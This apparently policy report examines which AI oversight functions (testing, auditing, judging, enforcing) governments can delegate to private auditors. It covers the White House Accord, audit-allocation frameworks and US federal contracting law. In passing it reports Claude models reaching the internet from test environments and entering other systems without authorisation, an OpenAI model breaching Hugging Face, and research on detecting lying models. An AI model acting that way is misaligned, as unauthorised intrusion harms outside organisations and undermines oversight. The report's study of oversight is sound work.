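# Which AI oversight functions can safely be delegated to private third-party auditors

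## What AI oversight consists of and who does it today

AI oversight means finding out what an AI model can do and how well its maker controls it, deciding whether that is acceptable, and acting when it is not. AI companies do much of this work on their own products, and governments do some of it. A few private organisations also test models and check companies. Governments have begun to rely on them, partly because they have expertise that public agencies lack and partly because legislation is slow. Other fields, such as aircraft certification and financial auditing, have relied on private checks for decades, with mixed results. How much a government can safely delegate depends on the oversight function, so this section first names the functions.

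A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do (can it exploit a flaw in a bank's software?), what it tends to do (does it try to exploit the flaw when nobody asked?), or how well its safeguards hold (can a user persuade it to do something it has refused to do?). In an audit, someone outside the company checks its claims, systems or conduct against a stated standard and judges whether they meet it. Auditors may use evaluations as evidence, but much of the evidence they need doesn't come from running the model, such as board minutes, access logs and records of who had the authority to stop a launch.

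Technical evaluation and assurance call for different people. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals have experience with governance, internal controls and supporting evidence. Desai says neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

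A third-party auditor is a private organisation, for-profit or non-profit, other than the AI company itself. Oversight is delegated when the state relies on such an auditor to do oversight work, whether the state or the company pays for it. A company may also hire auditors for its own reasons, but this counts as delegation only if a government relies on their findings instead of checking for itself.

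### The nine oversight functions

Overseeing an AI model that may be able to break into computer networks involves nine tasks. Each is an oversight function, meaning that one body could do it while others did the rest.

1. Setting standards. Someone writes down what is acceptable, for instance that a model able to break into a well-defended network unaided may go on sale only with safeguards that block such use.
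2. Designing tests. That sentence has to become something measurable: a set of practice networks, a time limit, a rule on how much help the model gets, a way of counting successes.
3. Running tests and collecting evidence. Testers set the model loose on the practice networks and keep the logs. They may also read the company's internal records and interview its engineers.
4. Judging evidence against the standard. Suppose the model got into three networks out of ten. Somebody must say whether that makes it "able" in the sense of the standard.
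5. Deciding on release or restriction. A bad result does not settle what happens next. The company might delay the model, sell it only to selected customers, or add safeguards and try again.
6. Monitoring after release. Users find uses that testers missed, and companies keep changing their models.
7. Investigating incidents. When a model does break into something, investigators reconstruct how it happened and which control failed.
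8. Enforcing. Someone orders a remedy, imposes a fine or goes to court.
9. Licensing auditors. If private firms do any of the above, somebody decides which firms may, inspects their work and removes the bad ones.

Everyday usage doesn't distinguish between several of these functions. A company that announces an "independent audit" may have paid an outside firm to design the tests, run them and judge the results, or only to read the logs of tests that the company designed and ran itself. Regulators, like the customers Desai warns about, can mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside the audit's scope.

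### Three arrangements for using a private auditor

One firm could run identical tests under three quite different legal and financial arrangements.

In a state-hired audit, a public agency chooses the auditor, pays it and receives the report, so the auditor's next contract depends on satisfying the agency. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. Because the auditor is a government contractor, government contracting law applies. In the United States, that law reserves "inherently governmental functions" for federal employees, meaning work so closely tied to the public interest that contractors may not do it.

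In a mandated audit, a statute requires the company to hire an outside auditor, just as US law requires companies listed on a stock exchange to pay an accounting firm to examine their books. Government contracting rules do not apply, because the state buys nothing. The statute may raise a constitutional question, though, if it gives the auditor's verdict legal force. Under the US private nondelegation doctrine, private bodies may assist a public agency but may not hold its governing power unsupervised. The auditor's incentives also change, because the company is now the client. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, unless the statute takes the choice of auditor or control of the fee away from the company.

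In a voluntary audit, the company hires an auditor because it wants to or has promised to, and the state relies on the result. A private contract sets the scope of the work, including what the auditor may see and publish, as the 2026 contracts between AI companies and evaluators do. The company can narrow that contract or decline to renew it. The nondelegation doctrine hardly applies, because nobody has transferred any legal power. This makes the voluntary audit the easiest of these arrangements to set up, but it also gives the government the least control. The government has no right to the report, no say over the scope, and no licence to revoke if the work is poor. A less visible loss is the inspectors the government doesn't hire and the laws it doesn't pass because it relies on these audits.

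### How delegation fails

Delegation can go wrong in three ways, and all of them can occur under any of these arrangements.

- Capture: the auditor comes to serve the interests of the company it checks. An evaluator who hopes for next year's contract moves a serious finding from the summary to an appendix.
- Capacity loss: the state stops doing the work itself and can no longer tell whether others do it well. An agency that let its own testers go receives a clean report and has nobody who can see that the tests were too easy.
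- Accountability gap: harm follows from bad oversight, and neither the state, the auditor nor the company can be made to answer. After a disaster the agency points to the auditor, the auditor points to the narrow scope in its contract, and the company points to the clean report.

Auditors can be captured without being bribed. Desai describes ordinary ways they lose independence. An audit firm may review controls it helped design, or a developer may dispute a finding and push to narrow the audit's scope to exclude it. Capacity loss makes this worse because an agency without its own testers is unlikely to notice.

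### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The main US arrangement in December 2026 is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. In the Accord, "super intelligence" refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), not only to machines far beyond human ability. An executive order of the same day replaced the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

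Five chief executives signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the sixth signatory. The document runs to two pages, one of them a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

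1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are also to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
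3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and oversees the repairs.

Mascellino connects the clause on hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own testing incidents.

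In Mascellino's account, the external auditor's reports go to the company's board committee, and the government is not listed among the recipients. If the White House wanted to rely on these audits, it would therefore need the companies to share the results, which is a weak arrangement even for voluntary auditing. The Accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, who points out this gap, would profit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the criticism is still valid because two companies could keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour.

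Nothing compels the developers to keep the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and the administration announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. The Accord's text allows, though, that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was "a start".

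The September text had no dates. Those came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI, which the September reports had named. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the resulting timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies only "aim" to have the board committee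 meet by the end of January.

Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing an engagement letter on 30 December, and still have no completed audit a year later.

The order of the dates is also odd. An audit needs a standard, but the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they are required to have even a minimum one. During that month, an auditor can plan or measure the company against whatever their contract specifies. The standards will be internal, so each company will write the test that its own auditor applies. Wheeler's (2026) central complaint in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* is that the Accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

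It is also somewhat unclear which function the auditor would perform. Under the September text, the auditor would assess whether controls work, which means judging evidence against a standard. In the December statement, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring requires continuous work and standing access to the company's systems, while a periodic assessment requires neither. A company could defend either reading but is more likely to choose the cheaper one.

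### Audit duties in California, New York and the EU

Statutes elsewhere require little outside auditing. As enacted, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but not to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended in 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure rather than compulsory audits. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act adds independent external evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and find none.

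### Who performs each function now

Because so little auditing is compulsory, auditors have developed services that AI companies and their customers wanted to buy. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, describes a race to become the accepted evaluator of frontier models. The candidates include METR, a non-profit research group, and Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor. Curi notes that some existing methods began as marketing, to advertise how well new models did at coding and mathematics. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations still don't cover basic questions, such as how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary with the wording of a prompt. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so Syphard has an interest in criticising those of others, but his complaint is specific enough for a buyer to check.

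Some White House officials and AI executives consider the established groups too close to the leading companies. METR investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. None of this shows that METR softened a finding. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and its spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that former employees of the developers are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right, so excluding everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people with the skills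 to do this work.

Private bodies are writing standards as well as applying them. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, mentions a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC developed with input from several prominent AI companies. AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now offer a joint product that combines an established type of security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

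The federal government has a modest testing role. An order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a review of frontier models before release, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes as voluntary. Government testing institutes also exist, in the United States and abroad. Put together with the Accord, the American division of labour in December 2026 looks roughly like this:

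| Function | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Setting standards | The companies, each for itself and in regular joint meetings; private framework writers such as AIUC |
| Designing tests | The companies, non-profits such as METR, and commercial evaluators |
| Running tests and collecting evidence | The same bodies, plus federal reviewers when a company volunteers a model |
| Judging evidence against the standard | The company's own team and, under the Accord, the auditor it hires |
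| Deciding on release or restriction | The company |
| Monitoring after release | The company; possibly its auditor, on one reading of the December statement |
| Investigating incidents | The company, sometimes with outside investigators such as METR |
| Enforcing | Nobody, for the Accord itself; public authorities and courts, where an existing law applies |
| Licensing auditors | No federal body; some firms hold private accreditation |

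Very little in the right-hand column belongs to the state. "Delegating" is therefore a slightly inaccurate word for the American case, because the government never performed most of these functions. An official who decided that one of them must be public would usually have to build the capacity from nothing. Enforcement is the partial exception, though private parties also take legal action. After the Hugging Face breach, Duball reports, a legal advocacy group and a law firm brought a class action against OpenAI in a California court, alleging a violation of the state's computer-fraud statute.

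## Separating the functions and ranking them by the cost of error

Mistakes in some parts of an audit can do much more harm than mistakes in others. Suppose an audit team examines a company whose model might help people make biological weapons. One member checks whether the company's safety committee met as often as its policy requires. Another tries to get the model to give instructions for culturing a dangerous virus, and a third judges whether its answers would help an attacker. A mistake about the meetings would make the company look better run than it is, and next year's auditor may well notice. But if the third member misjudges the answers, the company may release a dangerous model, and the error could go unnoticed until there is an attack.

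Anyone deciding what to delegate should therefore first split the audit into parts, then ask how much harm an error in each part could do and how likely someone else is to catch it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) offers a full method for doing this, derived from industries that already have auditors.

### Three stages and three objects

Stein and colleagues divide every audit into three stages: developing the methods and rules, collecting evidence, and judging it. These stages cover the first four of the nine oversight functions. Judging includes writing the report and deciding whether the evidence calls for more tests or corrections. The method doesn't cover what happens after the report, such as publication and enforcement, so it can't settle who should fine a company or block a release.

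They also divide audits by what the auditor examines:

- A governance audit looks at how the company manages risk: who is responsible for what, how it documents its data, what it would do in an emergency.
- A security audit looks at the defences that keep outsiders from stealing or tampering with the company's models and data.
- A model audit looks at the AI model itself, through standard question sets, adversarial tests in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour, or studies of the model's effects on people and society.

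Model audits also vary in how much of the model the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, as a customer would. Grey-box access also lets the auditor examine some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access all of them.

### How nine existing regimes divide the work

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. They rated each regime high, medium or low on several factors and checked which ratings went with a larger role for public bodies. Four factors, which they group as "criticality", stood out: the harm a failure could do to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information an auditor sees. The table gives their ratings, with the regimes in order of public involvement.

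| Regime | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty of risk | Cost of verification | Sensitivity of information | Stages in which a public body takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | High | Medium | Medium | High | All three |
| Aircraft certification | Medium | Medium | High | High | All three |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | All three |
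| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | Medium | Low | Low | High | Two |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | High | Low | Low | High | Developing rules |
| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | Developing rules |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Developing rules |
| Securities ratings | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Developing rules |

These factors are a reasonable guide to how serious an error would be. Harm is the damage a mistake could do, and uncertainty makes a mistake more likely. A high cost of verification makes the mistake hard for others to find afterwards. Sensitivity adds a separate danger, that the audit itself could leak something harmful.

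The contrast is clearest between aircraft and radio devices. Certifying an aircraft takes on-site inspection and experiments in real conditions, and a crash kills people who had no say in the design. US public bodies are heavily involved in writing the rules, gathering the evidence and judging it. A radio device can be tested in a laboratory, and a faulty one does little harm. Manufacturers also make so many kinds that a public agency could hardly test them all. Private auditors therefore gather and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise them.

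The other rows fit this pattern less well. A power grid failure could be catastrophic and the information is sensitive, yet public bodies mostly write the rules and leave the rest to others. Large online platforms are rated low on harm, but the European Commission takes part in every stage. Some ratings are also doubtful. The table rates radio information as highly sensitive, while the study's main text calls it "less sensitive". The appendix's reason for the high rating, export controls on avionics, appears to be copied from the aircraft entry.

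More importantly, Stein and colleagues concede that they describe how existing regimes divide the work but don't measure whether those regimes succeed or show that the four factors caused the division. They assume that oversight works better when the auditor's characteristics suit the risk, and accept that politics and history also shaped each regime. Public involvement in aircraft oversight was high on their scale, but the Boeing 737 MAX disasters still exposed what Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call excessive self-certification and deference. A government that copied the aviation regime because of its high score could copy that weakness too.

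### What the method recommends for AI

Stein and colleagues apply the comparison in three steps. They first ask whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body should do the audit or appoint the auditor. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only where the risks are well understood and the test follows a standard procedure. They then ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access to do the work. A large volume of audits and little sensitive information favour private firms. Finally, they choose the type of auditor that fits those answers.

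The method is almost no help for AI as a whole. Stein and colleagues average their ratings over seven factors, the four above plus public attention, market concentration and the rarity of the skills involved, on a scale from 1 to 3. Radio devices score 1.43 and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants 2.66. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending mainly on how dangerous one expects it to be. The method is useful only when applied to separate parts of the audit, because the cost of verification and the sensitivity of information vary a great deal between them.

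Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in model tests that concern critical risks, such as national security risks, and that need inside access or expose sensitive information. A test team might combine officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the AI company. The number of these tests might stay manageable because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. Even so, the public body could need hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. Private auditors could do governance audits, most security audits and standardised outside-access tests. The public body would accredit these auditors and set quality standards, with consequences for auditors that fail to meet them.

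Security audits are the weak point in this allocation. Stein and colleagues assign them to private firms because other industries have mature methods for them, but also call security information sensitive because of AI's relevance to national security. They make an exception for "certain kinds of security audits" without saying which. An auditor who learns how a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, knows much of what a thief would want to know. Reviewing those protections probably belongs with the critical model tests, while checking that staff use two-factor login does not.

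The line between inside and outside access also needs care. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what inside access is worth to an auditor. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each one could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They set three tasks:

- Estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than inside access did.
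- Detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input. Inside access was decisive.
- Detecting lies in the replies of four large language models. Seeing one internal layer was crucial, and extra queries and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on, deeper access did not always help.

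The target models in the first two tasks were small classifiers, far simpler than a frontier model, so the exact trade-offs won't carry over. The pattern still supports a public role in some inside-access tests, because inside access helped most where the evidence might be deceptive, which is also where errors are hardest for anyone else to find. But the type of access alone shouldn't decide who runs a test. A private firm could reasonably use inside access to check a model for unfairness, and an outside-access test of a catastrophic risk may be too important to leave to an auditor the company chose.

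### The case for private execution

Brundage and colleagues instead want auditing to be "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", including audits that rely on deep access to a company's confidential information. They first argue that private organisations can build expertise and adapt to new kinds of models faster than most governments, which find it hard to do either. Frontier models change quickly, and examining them takes sustained access to internal details and rare technical skills that most governments struggle to recruit and keep.

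They propose that governments set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent or misleading work. Their main precedent is financial auditing, where private firms examine the accounts and public authorities make and enforce the rules.

Another argument for private auditing is that it divides power over AI oversight. Governments will already control regulation, enforcement and national security policy. If they also did the auditing, one institution would hold most of the power, and its failures would affect every part of oversight at once. Private auditors have different incentives and expertise, so they should fail in different ways.

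Many of the contributors work for organisations that could gain from this arrangement, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. That is a reason to check the arguments rather than dismiss them.

The argument from ability is strong for most audits but weaker for the most critical tests. Brundage and colleagues themselves report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. They also report that most outside evaluators had only outside access at the end of 2025, and that some trials of deeper access involved government institutes. So a few governments have already done useful work of the kind that Stein and colleagues would reserve for them. This doesn't show that they could do it for every model, or that a government without such an institute could build one in time.

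Financial auditing is a poor precedent for these tests. Stein and colleagues rate company accounts low on both harm and uncertainty. False accounts can ruin investors, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as failures of financial auditing, but false accounts can't help anyone start an epidemic. The precedent does support using private auditors for work that resembles accounting, such as checking records against a written rule.

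The argument about power has gained force since January 2026. Stein and colleagues treat public bodies as likely to be independent, though they note that politics can interfere. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at CAISSI, a federal AI safety centre that is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, are reporting informally to a White House office. That office would be well placed to hear early of a politically inconvenient test result and press for changes, so a public tester that is independent of the company may still not be independent of the government.

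Private auditors have drawbacks too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. If several auditors accept similar terms from the same few companies, they are likely to fail in the same way, so having several protects the public less than it seems to. Auditors' neutrality is also disputed for political reasons. Curi notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger.

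Both proposals would have private firms do most of the work under public supervision. They differ mainly on a small group of tests for severe risks, where an error seems harmful enough to justify direct public involvement wherever a competent public body exists. The worry about concentrated power is a good reason to add a back-check, in which a separate team repeats part of the work to see whether the first result was true. A private team could back-check the public one. This costs more than relying on either team alone, so it makes sense only for the critical tests.

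### Who should write the tests

Splitting an audit by stage creates a problem because the stages depend on one another. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. Some tests also have to be adjusted many times to fit a particular model, so the people who write them need almost as much access as the people who run them. An agency that buys a finished test from a contractor and judges the scores itself may not understand what the scores mean.

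The memo lists eight criteria for choosing who develops a test. Four depend on the risk:

- the expertise it calls for, such as knowledge of virology;
- the sensitivity of the information, including whether developers need security clearances;
- urgency, since a near-term danger with no adequate test favours whoever can write one fastest;
- incentives, since a more serious risk calls for a developer with a stronger interest in preventing it.

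The others depend on the method:

- how much access to the model the developer needs;
- what the test costs to develop;
- the technical skill involved, for example in getting a model to reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out;
- how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works.

Thurnherr and colleagues apply these criteria in two rounds. They first rule out anyone who lacks the clearance, access, money or skill to develop the test. They then ask which of the remaining candidates would be quickest and which are independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. A government institute can develop the test alone or with contractors, the institute or an AI company can fund a third party to do it, or the company can develop the test itself.

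Verifiability is the most useful addition to the four factors. A test developer with a conflict of interest can still write a test safely if a public body would soon find out that it didn't work. For example, if an AI company writes a test of whether its model can find flaws in software, an agency could run the test on models whose abilities it already knows and check whether the scores rank them correctly. A test for a form of deception that nobody has yet observed would be much harder to verify, so the test developer's independence matters more. The criteria are not weighted, though, and Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that several depend on poorly studied questions, such as how large particular AI risks are. Two officials could therefore apply the criteria honestly and choose different test developers.

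### Two audits scored

The biological-weapons test and the check on a company's safety policy make a good comparison because one company might need both in the same month. In the first, testers with inside access try to find out whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. In the second, a reviewer checks whether the company has done what its published safety policy promised. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, which asks whether the policy is good enough to control the risk. A reasonable scoring looks like this:

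| Factor | Biological-weapons test with inside access | Check that a company followed its own safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | High: a missed ability could contribute to mass deaths | Medium: a missed breach weakens protection, but other tests may still catch a dangerous model |
| Uncertainty of risk | Medium to high: testers can't foresee every way a model might help | Low to medium: the commitments are in writing, but some are vague |
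| Cost of verification | High: specialists must work on the model for weeks | Low to medium: reviewers mostly need records and interviews |
| Sensitivity of information | High: the test may draw on classified knowledge, and its results could guide an attacker | Medium: reviewers see confidential records, and sometimes details of security systems |

The ratings for cost rest partly on estimates that Stein and colleagues gathered from 11 practitioners. Within a few years, an adversarial test of a critical risk might take 10 to 100 people one month, while documenting a company's internal procedures might take one to three people two to eight weeks. On the same scale from 1 to 3, the biological test averages between 2.75 and 3 over the four factors, above both aircraft certification and nuclear cybersecurity at 2.5. The policy check averages between 1.5 and 2, between company accounts and power-grid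 cybersecurity. Someone else might move a rating by one step, but the biological test would still average higher than the policy check.

A public body should therefore lead the biological test at every stage. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that government institutes develop it in-house, because it may need classified information, and government weapons experts can contribute without spreading that information further. Engineers from the AI company can help run the test, since they know the model best, but they shouldn't judge the result. The answer changes if researchers instead measure how much a model helps volunteers with tasks that involve only unclassified biology. The possible harm is still high, but the work needs neither clearances nor inside access. For that study, Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies fund several third parties, and perhaps require AI companies to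 develop tests that others can verify.

Private firms can collect and judge the evidence for the policy check. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews but low on AI expertise, and evaluation firms such as METR high on AI expertise but low on compliance experience. They suggest combining the two kinds of firm. Leaks are a real but manageable danger. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and recommend measures such as logging which files a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

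The case for delegating this check depends on how precise the policy is. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. No conduct could breach that sentence, so a reviewer can only mark it as met or invent a stricter requirement. The more a policy relies on such wording, the more the result depends on the reviewer's judgement, and the weaker the comparison with accounting becomes. A clean result also shows only that the company followed its policy, which may be inadequate.

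The White House Accord does not distinguish between these two kinds of work. The auditor that each company hires is to assess all its controls, including those for biological risks. Based on the scores above, such an auditor is a sensible choice for checking that the controls exist and that staff use them. A public body, or experts it appoints, should assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

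## Finding out which functions the law reserves to public officials

US law would let a federal agency pay a contractor to run an inside-access test for biological weapons, even though the harm an error could cause is a strong reason for a public body to lead that test. The rules on reserved work are mainly about who makes decisions for the government, and much less about how bad a mistake would be. So even when the law allows an agency to delegate a function, the agency still has to decide whether it should.

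### The definition in the FAIR Act

The main definition comes from the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998. The Act requires agencies to list their commercial work, meaning work that private firms could also do, and defines "inherently governmental function" to identify the rest. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, the Act counts a function as inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it.

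That sentence is nearly circular, but the Act goes on to explain it. The term covers work that requires discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgements in making decisions for the government. The Act names five kinds of act:

1. binding the United States to do something or not to do it, by contract, regulation, order or otherwise;
2. determining, protecting and advancing US interests, for example through diplomacy, military action or court proceedings;
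3. significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons;
4. appointing, directing or controlling federal officers and employees;
5. exerting ultimate control over federal property and money.

A federal order that stops a company from selling a model clearly belongs here, since it applies federal authority and affects the company's property.

The Act leaves out gathering information for officials and giving them advice, opinions or recommendations, as well as routine internal work such as guarding buildings and delivering mail. The exclusion for information and advice matters most for AI, because evaluators spend nearly all their time producing evidence and recommending what to conclude from it.

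Congress can also reserve a particular function by name, and its choices don't always follow from the general definition. According to the Congressional Research Service, for example, Congress has declared that operating and maintaining hydroelectric plants at Army Corps of Engineers projects is inherently governmental. Congress could do the same for frontier model testing, even if the general definition doesn't cover it.

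### The nature test and the discretion test

In 2008 Congress asked for a single definition that all agencies could use. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), the part of the White House budget office that sets purchasing policy, responded with Policy Letter 11-01. The letter adopts the FAIR Act definition and adds a list of 24 reserved functions, which agencies may not consider contracting out. They include criminal investigation, deciding the content and application of regulations, awarding contracts, and approving federal licensing actions and inspections.

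If neither the list nor a statute reserves the work, the agency applies two tests. Work that meets either one is inherently governmental.

Under the nature test, work is reserved to public officials if it exercises the sovereign powers of the United States, regardless of how much discretion it involves. Examples include arresting someone, sentencing a convicted person to prison, and representing the country in an intergovernmental body. An officer carrying out an arrest warrant may have very little discretion, but a contractor still can't take the officer's place.

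The discretion test applies to choices that commit the government to one course of action when others were available. A contractor may make such choices only if officials have already specified the range of acceptable decisions in rules or instructions, and if they oversee the contractor's choices and give final approval where necessary. Within those limits, contractors can use a good deal of judgement. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy expects them to decide which techniques to use, whom to consult and "how frequently to test".

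Suppose an agency wants to restrict any model that gives real help to someone attacking a hospital's computers. If the contract lets the auditor decide what "real help" means, and a positive finding triggers the restriction automatically, the auditor is making the government's decision. If officials instead define real help as a specified increase in novices' success rate on specified practice networks, and then confirm the result themselves, the auditor is measuring something that officials chose. An agency can therefore lawfully contract out more of the judging if it writes a precise standard.

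### Approval that is only a formality

An official's signature isn't enough if the contractor has in effect already made the decision. Under the policy letter, a contractor's involvement must not be so extensive, or its work "so close to a final agency product", that it pre-empts the official's judgement. In a discussion of contract prices, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy explains that approval becomes a "rubber stamp" when the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and can't evaluate the draft or consider alternatives to it.

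To avoid this, the agency needs enough trained employees to assess the work independently throughout the contract. It must also consider whether time pressure would prevent a proper review. AI oversight is likely to have trouble with both. If an agency receives a 200-page evaluation three days before a model's planned launch, and nobody on its staff can repeat any of the tests, the official in charge may be free to disagree with the contractor but has no basis for doing so. The contractor has then arguably taken over a reserved function, even if the report counts as "advice" under the contract.

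Some people who commented on the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's draft letter wanted to add a test that would reserve any function that would create serious risks if contractors performed it, because the government couldn't control their work well enough. This "principal-agent" test would have come closer to ranking functions by the harm an error could cause. The office rejected it because it doubted that the test would identify significantly different functions and feared that it would confuse agencies. That may have been right for most contracts in 2011. For AI, though, the test could identify very different functions, because errors in some evidence-gathering are far more dangerous than errors in many formal decisions. An agency can still choose to keep a dangerous AI test in-house, but the discretion test is unlikely to require it.

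### Closely associated and critical functions

Contractors are allowed to do some work that is close to a reserved function. The policy letter calls this work "closely associated" and gives examples, including drafting regulations, interpreting the law for officials, providing inspection services, and any work that might give the contractor access to confidential business information. An evaluation of an unreleased model would almost always qualify under the last example alone.

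An agency must give special consideration to having its own employees do closely associated work. If it hires a contractor anyway, the letter's checklist requires it to:

- write the range of acceptable decisions into the contract, along with a process for reviewing them;
- assign enough qualified employees to supervise the work;
- identify contractors and their reports as such wherever the public might mistake them for the government's;
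- avoid or reduce conflicts of interest, for instance by checking for them before awarding the contract.

For an AI evaluation, the conflict check should cover work that the evaluator does for the company being tested, and for its competitors.

About 30,000 people sent the Office of Federal Procurement Policy a form letter asking it to reserve closely associated and critical functions for federal employees as well. The office refused because a ban would cut agencies off from useful expertise, such as that of federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run under long-term government sponsorship. These centres may do closely associated or critical work, but they too may not perform inherently governmental functions.

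A critical function is one that an agency needs in order to carry out its mission and stay in control of it. Contractors may do much of this work if the agency's own employees can understand what the agency needs, manage the contractor and, if the contractor defaults, keep critical operations going in-house or with another firm. Whether a function is critical depends on the agency. Testing frontier models is presumably critical for CAISI, the federal AI safety centre, but not for an office that processes farm subsidies, even if it wants a chatbot.

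The same work can be both closely associated and critical. For example, CAISI might supervise an evaluator closely enough to keep it from making official decisions, yet still be unable to function if the evaluator went out of business.

### What the 2025–26 rewrite changed

The policy letter is guidance, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, forbids agencies to contract out reserved work. It has long dealt with the subject in subpart 7.5. In April 2025 an executive order directed officials to cut the FAR down to what is required by statute or needed for sound procurement. The council that maintains the FAR first issued model text, which agencies could use immediately in place of the codified rules. Virtually all federal agencies adopted it, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law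 firm Wiley.

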